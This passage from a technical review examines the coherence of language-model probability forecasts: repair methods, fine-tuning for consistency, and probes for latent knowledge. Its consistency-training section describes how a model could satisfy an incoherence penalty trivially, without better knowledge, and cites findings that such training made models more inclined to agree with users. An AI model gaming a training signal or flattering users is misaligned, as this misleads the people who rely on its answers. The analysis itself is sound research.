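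The analysts also judged the probabilities of "friendly" and "hostile", which are complements because two of the four tribes were friendly and the other two hostile. These probabilities added to 98% on average in one group and 95% in the other, neither clearly different from 100%. Judging by the reported test statistics, individual totals had a standard deviation of about 18 to 20 points. The large gain from coherentizing therefore came from the four-way judgment, since the complement pair had little average excess to remove.

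### ArbitrageForecaster

ArbitrageForecaster applies the log-odds repair to a language model automatically. When a user asks about P, it takes these steps:

1. It asks the underlying model for a forecast for P.
2. It writes the negation, not-P, and asks the model for a forecast for that in a separate call.
3. It finds the pair of coherent prices that guarantees a trader the largest profit against those two forecasts.
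4. It returns the new price for P.

The system can run several consistency checks in sequence. It gives the current forecast more weight as more answers go into it, so that later checks don't count too much. After the negation check turns 0.70 and 0.50 into 0.604, that forecast has a weight of 2. If a paraphrase of the question then receives 0.80 with a weight of 1, the result is 0.678, the log-odds average of all three estimates of P.

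One pass does not guarantee that the system's answers sum to one. When asked about not-P, the system writes the negation of not-P, which may be worded differently from P and receive a different forecast. Suppose the model gives that double negation 0.60. The repaired forecast for not-P then combines 0.50 with 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, which gives 0.449. The system's answers for P and not-P, 0.604 and 0.449, add to 1.053, so the gap has fallen from 20 points to about 5. A system that stored the original pair could avoid the problem by answering 1 − 0.604 when asked about not-P.

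Paleka and colleagues instead apply ArbitrageForecaster to itself, so that each pass after the first combines the previous pass's forecasts for P and not-P. They prove that if repeated passes settle on a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for every question, the guaranteed profit V goes to zero. The proof assumes that the forecasts settle, and Paleka and colleagues derive a condition for that only in the case of paraphrases.

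Each pass brings in more rewritten questions. After four passes, the original question has a weight of only 1/16 in the final log-odds. Its negation has 4/16, the double negation 6/16, the triple negation 4/16 and the quadruple negation 1/16. Negating a question twice usually roughly restores its meaning, so about half of the weight stays on versions that ask whether P will happen.

Cost also limits the method. One pass over all ten consistency checks takes 49 model calls, which cost about $0.02 per question with GPT-4o-mini. Four recursive passes would cost about $2,500 per question, so Paleka and colleagues tested only a few combinations. The table shows the results on questions from news articles.

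| Repair applied to GPT-4o-mini | Negation: mean V | Negation: pairs failing | All ten checks: mean V | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.036 | 43% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, one pass | 0.012 | 33% | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Negation, two passes | 0.007 | 22% | 0.041 | 0.202 |
| Negation, four passes | 0.004 | 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, four passes | 0.024 | 44% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
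| Negation and paraphrase, four passes | 0.003 | 6% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Four related questions in turn | 0.025 | 53% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The method in the last row uses the law of total probability. For each related question Q, the system obtains probabilities for Q, for P if Q is true, and for P if Q is false, then adjusts the forecast for P to be consistent with them.

Repairing negations made the forecasts for events and their negations more consistent with each other, but it made the model's forecasts less consistent overall. The mean V for the rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) rose from 0.062 to 0.131 after four passes. The forecasts for "A and B" also went outside their logical limits more often. One possible reason is that the model gives too little probability to "A and B will not both happen". The repair would then raise the forecast for both happening, perhaps above the forecast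 for A alone.

Judging by the Brier scores, the negated questions seem to have been the problem. All four repairs in the table that used negations made the forecasts less accurate, while the two based only on paraphrases or related questions made them slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy, which is reasonable for differences this small.

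The direct forecasts score 0.185 and the average scores 0.204, so by the averaging identity the implied forecasts must score roughly between 0.22 and 0.24. The range is approximate because the identity concerns plain averages. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so GPT-4o-mini's answers to the negated questions contained little useful information. This does not contradict the accuracy theorem, because these scores leave out the forecasts for not-P.

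### Combining forecasts from several models

Gaps can also appear when a system sends related questions to different models. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered each question eight times. Kotawala averaged the answers, made each model's averages coherent with one another, and then chose at random which model's forecast to use for each question. Suppose one model gives P 0.70 and not-P 0.30, while another gives 0.50 to each. If the system takes P from the first and not-P from the second, the two probabilities sum to 1.20.

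The experiment covered 1,876 such combinations, with four kinds of logical relation. Negation, "A and B", and "A or B" came from Paleka and colleagues' questions. The fourth was sets of mutually exclusive outcomes from Polymarket, such as the candidates in an election. About 66% of the negation pairs had a gap. That is close to 90% of the pairs that mixed two models, since the draw picks the same model for both questions a quarter of the time.

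Kotawala repairs each combination by projection, replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent set. For a complement pair, the repaired forecast for P is

(1 + p − q) / 2

which is the plain average again. But because each model's forecasts were already coherent, 1 − q is simply the second model's forecast for P. The gap therefore measures how far two models disagree about P, and the repair averages their opinions. Any gain in accuracy comes from combining two forecasters, as it did when the analysts' answers were averaged, and does not show that a single model would improve by correcting its own inconsistency.

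Projection lowered the Brier score by 0.0137 on negation pairs, 0.0076 on "A and B" and 0.0048 on exclusive outcomes. The accuracy theorem guarantees some improvement on true negation pairs, but its size depends on how much the models disagreed.

On "A or B", the score rose by 0.0027. Projection cannot raise the total score if the recorded outcomes obey the assumed logic, so some outcomes must have violated it. Kotawala gives the same explanation. A faulty negation would worsen the score in the same way. If P and its supposed negation both resolve YES, forecasts of 0.70 and 0.50 have a total score of 0.34, and repairing them to 0.60 and 0.40 raises it to 0.52.

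Kotawala also repaired forecasts within single models, after recalibrating them with a curve fitted to resolved questions. The two steps together lowered the Brier score by 4% on negation pairs, compared with 21% on "A and B" and 37% on "A or B". The 4% figure is probably the best indication of what a complement repair can do for one model, although it also includes the effect of recalibration.

### Why the betting gain nearly vanished

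Kotawala tested whether the repair would matter to someone using the forecasts by turning 1,770 resolved combinations into bets. The bettor divides a stake among the events in proportion to their forecasts, and the payoff is the natural logarithm of the share placed on the event that happened. Exactly one event resolved YES in 1,252 of the bets. Repairing the forecasts before betting raised the average log payoff on those bets by 0.168, equivalent to 18% more money on the winning event. Kotawala's headline figure of 0.115 is the average gain over all 1,770 bets, with the others counted as zero.

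With two other betting rules, truncated Kelly and maximum entropy, the gain was only 0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.003 to 0.017). Bettors who follow these rules make the forecasts coherent before betting, so an earlier repair adds almost nothing. In the simplest case, a bettor who averages the forecast for P with one minus the forecast for not-P would give P a probability of 0.60 with either the raw pair (0.70 and 0.50) or the repaired one (0.60 and 0.40).

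Even the proportional bettor partly repairs a complement pair, because splitting money in proportion to 0.70 and 0.50 means dividing each number by their sum. That bettor puts 58.3% on P with the raw forecasts and 60% with the repaired ones. For negation pairs, the experiment therefore compares two repairs, division and averaging.

The 162 bets on exclusive outcomes made up 13% of the 1,252 bets but produced about 46% of the total gain. They gained 0.60 each on average, with a wide confidence interval of 0.15 to 1.15. The average gain of 0.168 per bet across all bets is therefore a poor guide to the value of repairing a question and its negation.

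On exclusive outcomes, stronger models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) reduced the average distance to the nearest coherent set from 0.118 to 0.072. Kotawala also had another language model reconcile the forecasts. On 100 sets of exclusive outcomes, this reduced the average distance from 0.214 to 0.028 but made seven sets less coherent. Projection removed the mismatch completely in about a millisecond, but it needs someone to specify how the questions are related, whereas the language model had to infer this from the text.

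### Dividing by confidence in rival claims

Wang and Stengel-Eskin use division to correct overconfidence in answers to factual questions. Their method, distractor-normalized coherence (DINCO), has the model generate several rival answers and rate its confidence in each one separately. If the model gives 60% to a person being born in 1980 and 60% to the same person being born in 1990, it probably does not know. The method divides the confidence in the main answer by the total:

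adjusted confidence = confidence in the answer / max(1, total confidence in the answer and its rivals)

For the two birth years, this gives 0.60 / 1.20 = 0.50. The method assumes that unfamiliarity with a topic multiplies the model's confidence in every rival answer by about the same factor. Division is exactly right when the factor is the same for all of them.

Rival answers can overlap, so a second model checks them, and those that repeat another rival or do not contradict the main answer count for less in the total. On 1,000 trivia questions, division improved Qwen3-8B's Brier score from 0.242 to 0.190 with this check, but worsened it to 0.335 without it.

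The full method then averages the adjusted confidence with a second measure, the share of repeated answers that agree with the main one. This improved the score further, to 0.155. The agreement measure alone scored 0.244, so combining the two measures worked better than using either one alone.

The advantage was smaller when the model stated its confidence as a number. For GPT-4.1 on a harder set of factual questions, the full method scored 0.183 with token probabilities but 0.251 with stated numbers. The agreement measure alone scored 0.252.

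Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the method on trivia, factual questions and biographies, not on forecasts. It would probably suit forecasts with several exclusive outcomes better than complement pairs, because GPT-5.1's probabilities added to about 128% on average for such sets and only about 103% for complement pairs. For the sets, dividing by the total would typically turn a forecast of 32% into 25%.

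The formula also leaves totals below one unchanged, which makes sense when the list of rivals may be missing the true answer. But a question and its negation cover every possibility, so a total below one is as much an error as one above it. If GPT-5.1's gaps followed a bell curve around +3 points with a standard deviation of 22, correcting only the positive ones would lower the average total from 103% to about 93%. Dividing by the sum in every case would be better for complement pairs.

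## Reconciling forecasts through their reasoning, and training for consistency

A second language model that reads the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts can make them more consistent and more accurate. Yuan and colleagues used this method to cut GPT-5.1's negation squared error by 89% and its Brier score by 9.3%. Their control experiments suggest that the gain in accuracy came from the additional reasoning, and that consistency contributed little or nothing. On the same questions, averaging each forecast with one minus the probability given to its negation would probably not have improved accuracy.

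Arithmetic repairs don't account for which of two conflicting forecasts has better evidence. In Yuan and colleagues' election example, the reasoning about a win by at least 1% might cover nomination procedures and party coalitions, while the reasoning about a win by at least 5% covers the economy and the polls. Someone who reads both can combine the evidence instead of averaging the forecasts.

### From one question to a cluster

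For each ForecastBench question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote several related ones:

- the negation;
- where possible, a set of alternatives that covers every other outcome without overlap (for a question about inflation between 2% and 3%, these could be "below 2%" and "above 3%");
- a chain of narrower and broader events, each of which implies the next.

The original and its related questions form a cluster, with 7.2 questions on average. Almost all of the 1,587 test clusters have a negation and a chain, but only 369 have a full set of alternatives.

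GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast every question in the cluster separately. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller open model, then received the whole cluster, including GPT-5.1's probabilities and explanations. Qwen made its new forecasts one question at a time, through the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so its forecasts for P and not-P may not sum to exactly one.

### The three-part loss

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen to minimise

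loss = 0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts + 0.33 × inconsistency

The Brier score covers only the original questions. The distance is the mean squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts across the whole cluster. It discourages the model from giving consistent but arbitrary numbers for the questions that have no Brier score.

The inconsistency term is the squared gap for a complement pair and the squared deviation of the summed probabilities from one for a set of alternatives. For a chain, it is five times the amount by which a narrower event's forecast exceeds a broader event's.

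The researchers separated the data by date.

| Set | Release dates of the questions | Resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | March 2, 2025 to February 15, 2026 | Before March 1, 2026 |
| Validation | March 1 to April 26, 2026 | Before May 10, 2026 |
| Test | May 10 to July 5, 2026 | After release |

Every training question resolved before the first validation question appeared, and every validation question resolved before the first test question appeared. The validation set determined which version of the model to keep.

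Qwen may still have memorized how some training questions resolved, because it came out in April 2026. Training could then have taught it to rely on memorized outcomes, which would not help on the test questions. Any such contamination would probably make the method look worse than it is.

### What improved

These are the results on the test questions, averaged over three training runs.

| Measure | GPT-5.1 | After reconciliation | Change |
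| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score, market questions | 0.1451 | 0.1291 | −11.1% |
| Brier score, dataset questions | 0.1582 | 0.1460 | −7.7% |
| Brier score, equally weighted | 0.1517 | 0.1375 | −9.3% |
| Brier score on the negations | 0.1765 | 0.1411 | −20.0% |
| Negation squared error | 0.0468 | 0.0052 | −88.9% |

The typical gap fell from 22 points to 7. On market questions, where it had been largest, it fell from 28 points to 9.

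Forecasts for the negations improved the most, although the Brier term did not include them. The researchers could have worked out the negations' outcomes from the originals, but they left those outcomes out of training. If the model's forecast for not-P is close to 1 minus its forecast for P, any improvement in the forecast for P also improves the forecast for not-P.

The three training runs improved the Brier score by between 8.7% and 9.8%, and the reported p-value for the average is 0.0012. That p-value is probably somewhat too low, because the significance test resamples questions as if they were independent, while many dataset questions are the same question with different resolution dates and so have related errors. The improvement is large enough that it would probably still be significant in a stricter test on market questions, which do not have this problem.

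### Simpler ways to adjust the same forecasts

Yuan and colleagues compared the trained model with five alternatives.

| Method | Brier score | Change | Change in negation squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | 0.1375 | −9.3% | −89% |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1417 | −6.6% | −76% |
| Projection onto consistent forecasts | 0.1474 | −2.8% | −100% |
| Shrinkage towards the cluster's average | 0.1503 | −0.9% | −15% |
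| Platt scaling | 0.1542 | +1.7% | +61% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the numbers | 0.1577 | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that made the forecasts perfectly consistent differed greatly in their effect on accuracy, but both were clearly less accurate than the trained model. They were also less accurate than the average of ten runs, which left a typical gap of 11 points.

Averaging ten runs is the strongest alternative to the trained model. The trained model's Brier score was 0.0042 lower, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.002 in favour of averaging to about 0.011 in favour of the trained model, so the result does not show that the two methods are equally accurate. The trained model needs about seven GPT-5.1 forecasts per question instead of ten, but it also requires writing the related questions and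 running Qwen.

Platt scaling moves forecasts away from 50% to correct for hedging. Here it multiplied the log-odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81%. Accuracy got worse, so excessive hedging was probably not GPT-5.1's main problem on these questions. Random variation may have already made single forecasts too extreme. The researchers took the coefficient from earlier work, and one fitted to the validation questions might have done better.

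Platt scaling also widens gaps. It leaves a pair such as 0.70 and 0.30 consistent, but turns 0.70 and 0.50 into 0.81 and 0.50.

When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts itself, they gave it the questions, the initial probabilities and a list of the rules, but not the explanations. They told it to reassess each probability and not merely force the numbers to agree. Its revised forecasts satisfied every rule but were less accurate than the initial ones, probably because it replaced forecasts based on web searches with judgments made without the search results.

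### Which part produced the gain

The researchers also removed or replaced one part of their method at a time. The p-values compare each version's accuracy with the full method's.

| Version | Brier score | Change from GPT-5.1 | Change in negation squared error | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.1375 | −9.3% | −89% | |
| No consistency term in the loss | 0.1370 | −9.7% | −52% | 0.70 |
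| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | 0.1382 | −8.9% | −72% | 0.78 |
| No explanations | 0.1476 | −2.7% | −85% | 0.0002 |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 instead of trained Qwen | 0.1428 | −5.8% | −22% | 0.17 |

Training without the consistency term produced slightly more accurate forecasts, but the difference could easily be chance. By the same rough calculation as before, the consistency term could have lowered the Brier score by at most about 0.002, or 1.5% of the original score. The term clearly improves consistency, since the typical gap would be 15 points without it instead of 7.

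Even without the term, the negation squared error halved. The model forecasts P and not-P from the same explanations, so the two answers are less likely to be inconsistent. This fits the share-price tests, where both versions of a question relied on the same figures.

Removing the explanations, by contrast, left the forecasts almost as consistent as with the full method but eliminated most of the gain in accuracy. The remaining gain of 2.7% is almost identical to the gain from projection. A model given only the numbers apparently learns little more than how to make them consistent.

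Related questions were not necessary either. In one version, the model instead read ten independent forecasts of the same question, with their explanations, and was about as accurate.

| Material | Probabilities only | Probabilities and explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten runs of the same question | −6.6% | −8.9% |
| Related questions | −2.8% | −9.3% |

The left column uses arithmetic (averaging and projection), and the right column uses the trained model. Explanations added about 2 percentage points for repeated runs and 6.5 for related questions. The larger increase for related questions makes sense because ten probabilities for the same event can be compared directly, whereas the probability of a different event is less informative about P. The explanation of a related forecast, however, may contain news that the first search missed. The related questions seem to have helped mainly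 by adding research on the same subject.

Untrained GPT-5.1 improved accuracy by 5.8% when it read the explanations but reduced it by 4.0% when it reconciled the numbers alone. The explanations are a plausible cause of the difference, but the two prompts also differed in other ways. Only the prompt without explanations listed the rules, and it had the model give all the probabilities at once.

The researchers did not train a comparison version of Qwen on a single forecast and its explanation, without other runs or related questions. Part of the 9.3% might come from learning which mistakes GPT-5.1 tends to make, such as giving too much weight to a certain kind of evidence, and one explanation might be enough for that.

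### What averaging each pair would have done

Yuan and colleagues did not test the simplest complement repair, the plain average of the direct and implied forecasts. Their published scores are enough to estimate the result with the averaging identity (the mean of the two Brier scores minus a quarter of the negation squared error):

(0.1517 + 0.1765) / 2 − 0.0468 / 4 = 0.1524

GPT-5.1's direct forecasts scored 0.1517, so averaging would not have improved the score. The estimated loss of 0.0007 is too small to conclude that averaging makes forecasts worse.

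Averaging lowers the combined score on P and not-P, as the accuracy theorem guarantees. The drop is 0.0234, and all of it comes from the negated question, whose score improves from 0.1765 to 0.1524.

Giving more weight to the direct forecast would help a little. The best weight, chosen with hindsight, is about 0.76, which lowers the Brier score to 0.1491, a 1.7% improvement. Averaging two answers to the original question would still do better, with a score of about 0.1461, a 3.6% improvement.

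Averaging ten runs of each version before combining them would not make the negations useful. The direct forecasts would score 0.1417, the forecasts implied by the negations about 0.1508, and the combination about 0.1434, which is worse than the direct forecasts alone. For this model and these questions, the negation does not seem to add useful information to repeated direct forecasts. Projection's gain of 2.8% probably came mainly from the other questions in the cluster.

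### Using negation to find what a model knows

These repairs act on a model's answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) applies the same rule to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The paper's method, contrast-consistent search, looks for what the model knows without being given any correct answers, and is meant to work even when the model's output is false.

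They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer attached, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They recorded the activations for both texts and subtracted the average activation for each answer, so that the words "yes" and "no" would not dominate. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. If the probe gives the two texts probabilities a and b, the loss is

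(a + b − 1)² + (the smaller of a and b)²

The first part is the squared gap. A probe could reduce it to zero by answering 50% to everything, so the second part rewards confidence.

| a | b | Squared gap | Confidence part | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

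The last two rows have the same loss, so the method can separate the questions into two groups without showing which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever labelling was more accurate. They suggest that questions joined by "and" could identify the "yes" group without the correct answers being known.

The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for the models' tendency to favour one label. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed high, at 83.8%.

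The confidence part of the loss is reasonable for questions with settled answers but unsuitable for forecasts. If an event has a 60% chance, the correct pair is 0.6 and 0.4, but the loss is much lower for 0.9 and 0.1, so a forecaster trained this way would learn to be overconfident.

### Untrue features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, disprove the method's assumption that few features other than truth reverse between a statement and its negation. For any property that divides the questions into two groups, a probe can give 1 to the "yes" text and 0 to the "no" text in one group, and do the reverse in the other. The two probabilities for every question then sum to one and are fully confident, so the loss is zero.

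The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training finds them, so the researchers also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than chance. Many of the probes instead perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

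A more realistic experiment added a character named Alice, whose opinion was also random. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probes then mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. In forecasting, the equivalent of Alice could be a pundit quoted in several retrieved articles.

These experiments do not refute the original accuracy figures. On ordinary data, the correct answer was often the most prominent difference between the questions, so the probe found it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to handle cases where something else is more prominent.

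The consistency rule may not have contributed much to the original results. Farquhar and colleagues cite Emmons's calculation that a standard statistical method, which finds the largest pattern in the differences between the paired activations, was about 97% to 98% as effective as the original method. As in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, most of the accuracy remained without an explicit penalty for inconsistency.

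### Building the rule into embeddings

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, tried a different way to recover probabilities from inside a model. They used questions about dice rolls, which have known probabilities. One question is about the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, and its complement is about the probability of rolling any other number.

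They trained a network to compress the model's embedding of each question (a long list of numbers) into ten numbers and then reconstruct it. They also required that reversing the sign of the first number should turn the embedding of an event into that of its complement. If z is the first number, the recovered probability is

e^z / (1 + e^z)

Reversing the sign of z changes a probability of 0.8 to 0.2, so if negating the event exactly reverses the sign, the two probabilities sum to one. The training used no true probabilities.

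On 480 new questions, Gemma 2 9B's average absolute gap fell from 13.7 points to 3.8. But the recovered probabilities were not more accurate. Their mean squared distance from the true probabilities was 0.101, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated answers, and the difference could be due to chance. Dividing each stated probability by the pair's sum, which requires no training, removed nearly the whole gap and had about the same error.

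Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that coherent answers can be wrong, as when a fair coin is given a 10% probability of heads and 90% of tails. Their constraint could not detect this mistake. Reversing the sign of the first number for every question would make all the likely events appear unlikely but satisfy the constraint equally well. Accuracy and coherence both improved when they instead showed Gemma the two events in one prompt and let it reason before answering.

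### Training on coherence without outcomes

Developers can also penalize incoherence during training. Andrews proposes a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. A developer would generate sets of events whose logical relations are known, ask the model for each event's probability, calculate the profit, and train the model to reduce it. Another model could search for the questions that produce the largest violations. The sets could also include different wordings of the same event, so that the model would be penalized for giving them different probabilities.

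This training needs no resolved questions, so developers could generate as much training material as they liked, including questions about the distant future. Andrews and Sarkar add that the profit is an exact score for a whole set of answers, which may make it a less noisy training signal than another model's judgment. Both papers propose this kind of training, but neither tests it.

For a complement pair, the penalty is zero for 0.60 and 0.40, for 0.70 and 0.30, and for 0.05 and 0.95, whether or not the event happens. A model could therefore eliminate the penalty in several ways without knowing more about the event:

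- It could answer 50% to both questions.
- It could leave its forecast for P unchanged and learn to answer the negation with 1 minus that forecast.
- It could become confident in a false view of the event and apply it to both questions.

Learning to subtract the event's probability from one is the most harmless of these, and it would help anyone who asks negated questions. But it would not improve the original forecasts, and researchers could no longer use a sum-to-one check to tell how noisy those forecasts are.

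Consistency training can still improve accuracy if it makes a model combine information it already has. A model that learned to give the average of its direct and implied forecasts in a single answer would get the benefit of averaging without the second call. It would gain nothing beyond that, and for GPT-5.1 the benefit of averaging appears to be about zero. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) has a similar aim. A model's probabilities tend to shift as it repeatedly answers a question and then settle, and the paper fine-tunes the model to reach the settled probabilities without the repeated answers. These probabilities are more stable, but the loss doesn't include outcomes, so the training doesn't check whether they are right.

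Andrews accepts that coherence is not enough and recommends the penalty only alongside other training signals. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models on consistency much more broadly. They warn about trivial solutions, such as answers so cautious that they never contradict each other, and recommend combining consistency with an ordinary training objective or keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Yuan and colleagues' loss does both. Consistency training can remove bad habits, but Pres and colleagues also cite experiments in which it made models more inclined to agree with the user.

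Consistency can also supplement another objective. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that labels examples without correct answers, mainly by looking for labels that the model can predict from one another. Giving every example the same label would trivially meet that goal, so the method adds simple logical rules to prevent this, such as not marking two contradictory claims as true. This seems a more realistic use of the negation rule than relying on it alone to find the truth.

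### When accuracy improves and the gap grows

Training on outcomes teaches a model something about events, but it does not necessarily reduce the complement gap. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 questions written from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Most questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, had a name or a place as the answer. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and how well the stated probability matched the result.

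The model became more accurate, including on Metaculus questions. On Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks for questions that resolve by 2028, its violations fell by 44% on the arbitrage metric and 19% on the frequentist metric. But on the negation check, violations rose by 46% and 37% respectively.

One possible reason is that the model had little practice with yes-or-no questions, and probably even less with negated ones. It may also have hedged less after training, which would widen its gaps. Andrews cites this study as evidence that training on outcomes reduces arbitrage violations, which is true of the checks taken together but not of the check on an event and its negation.
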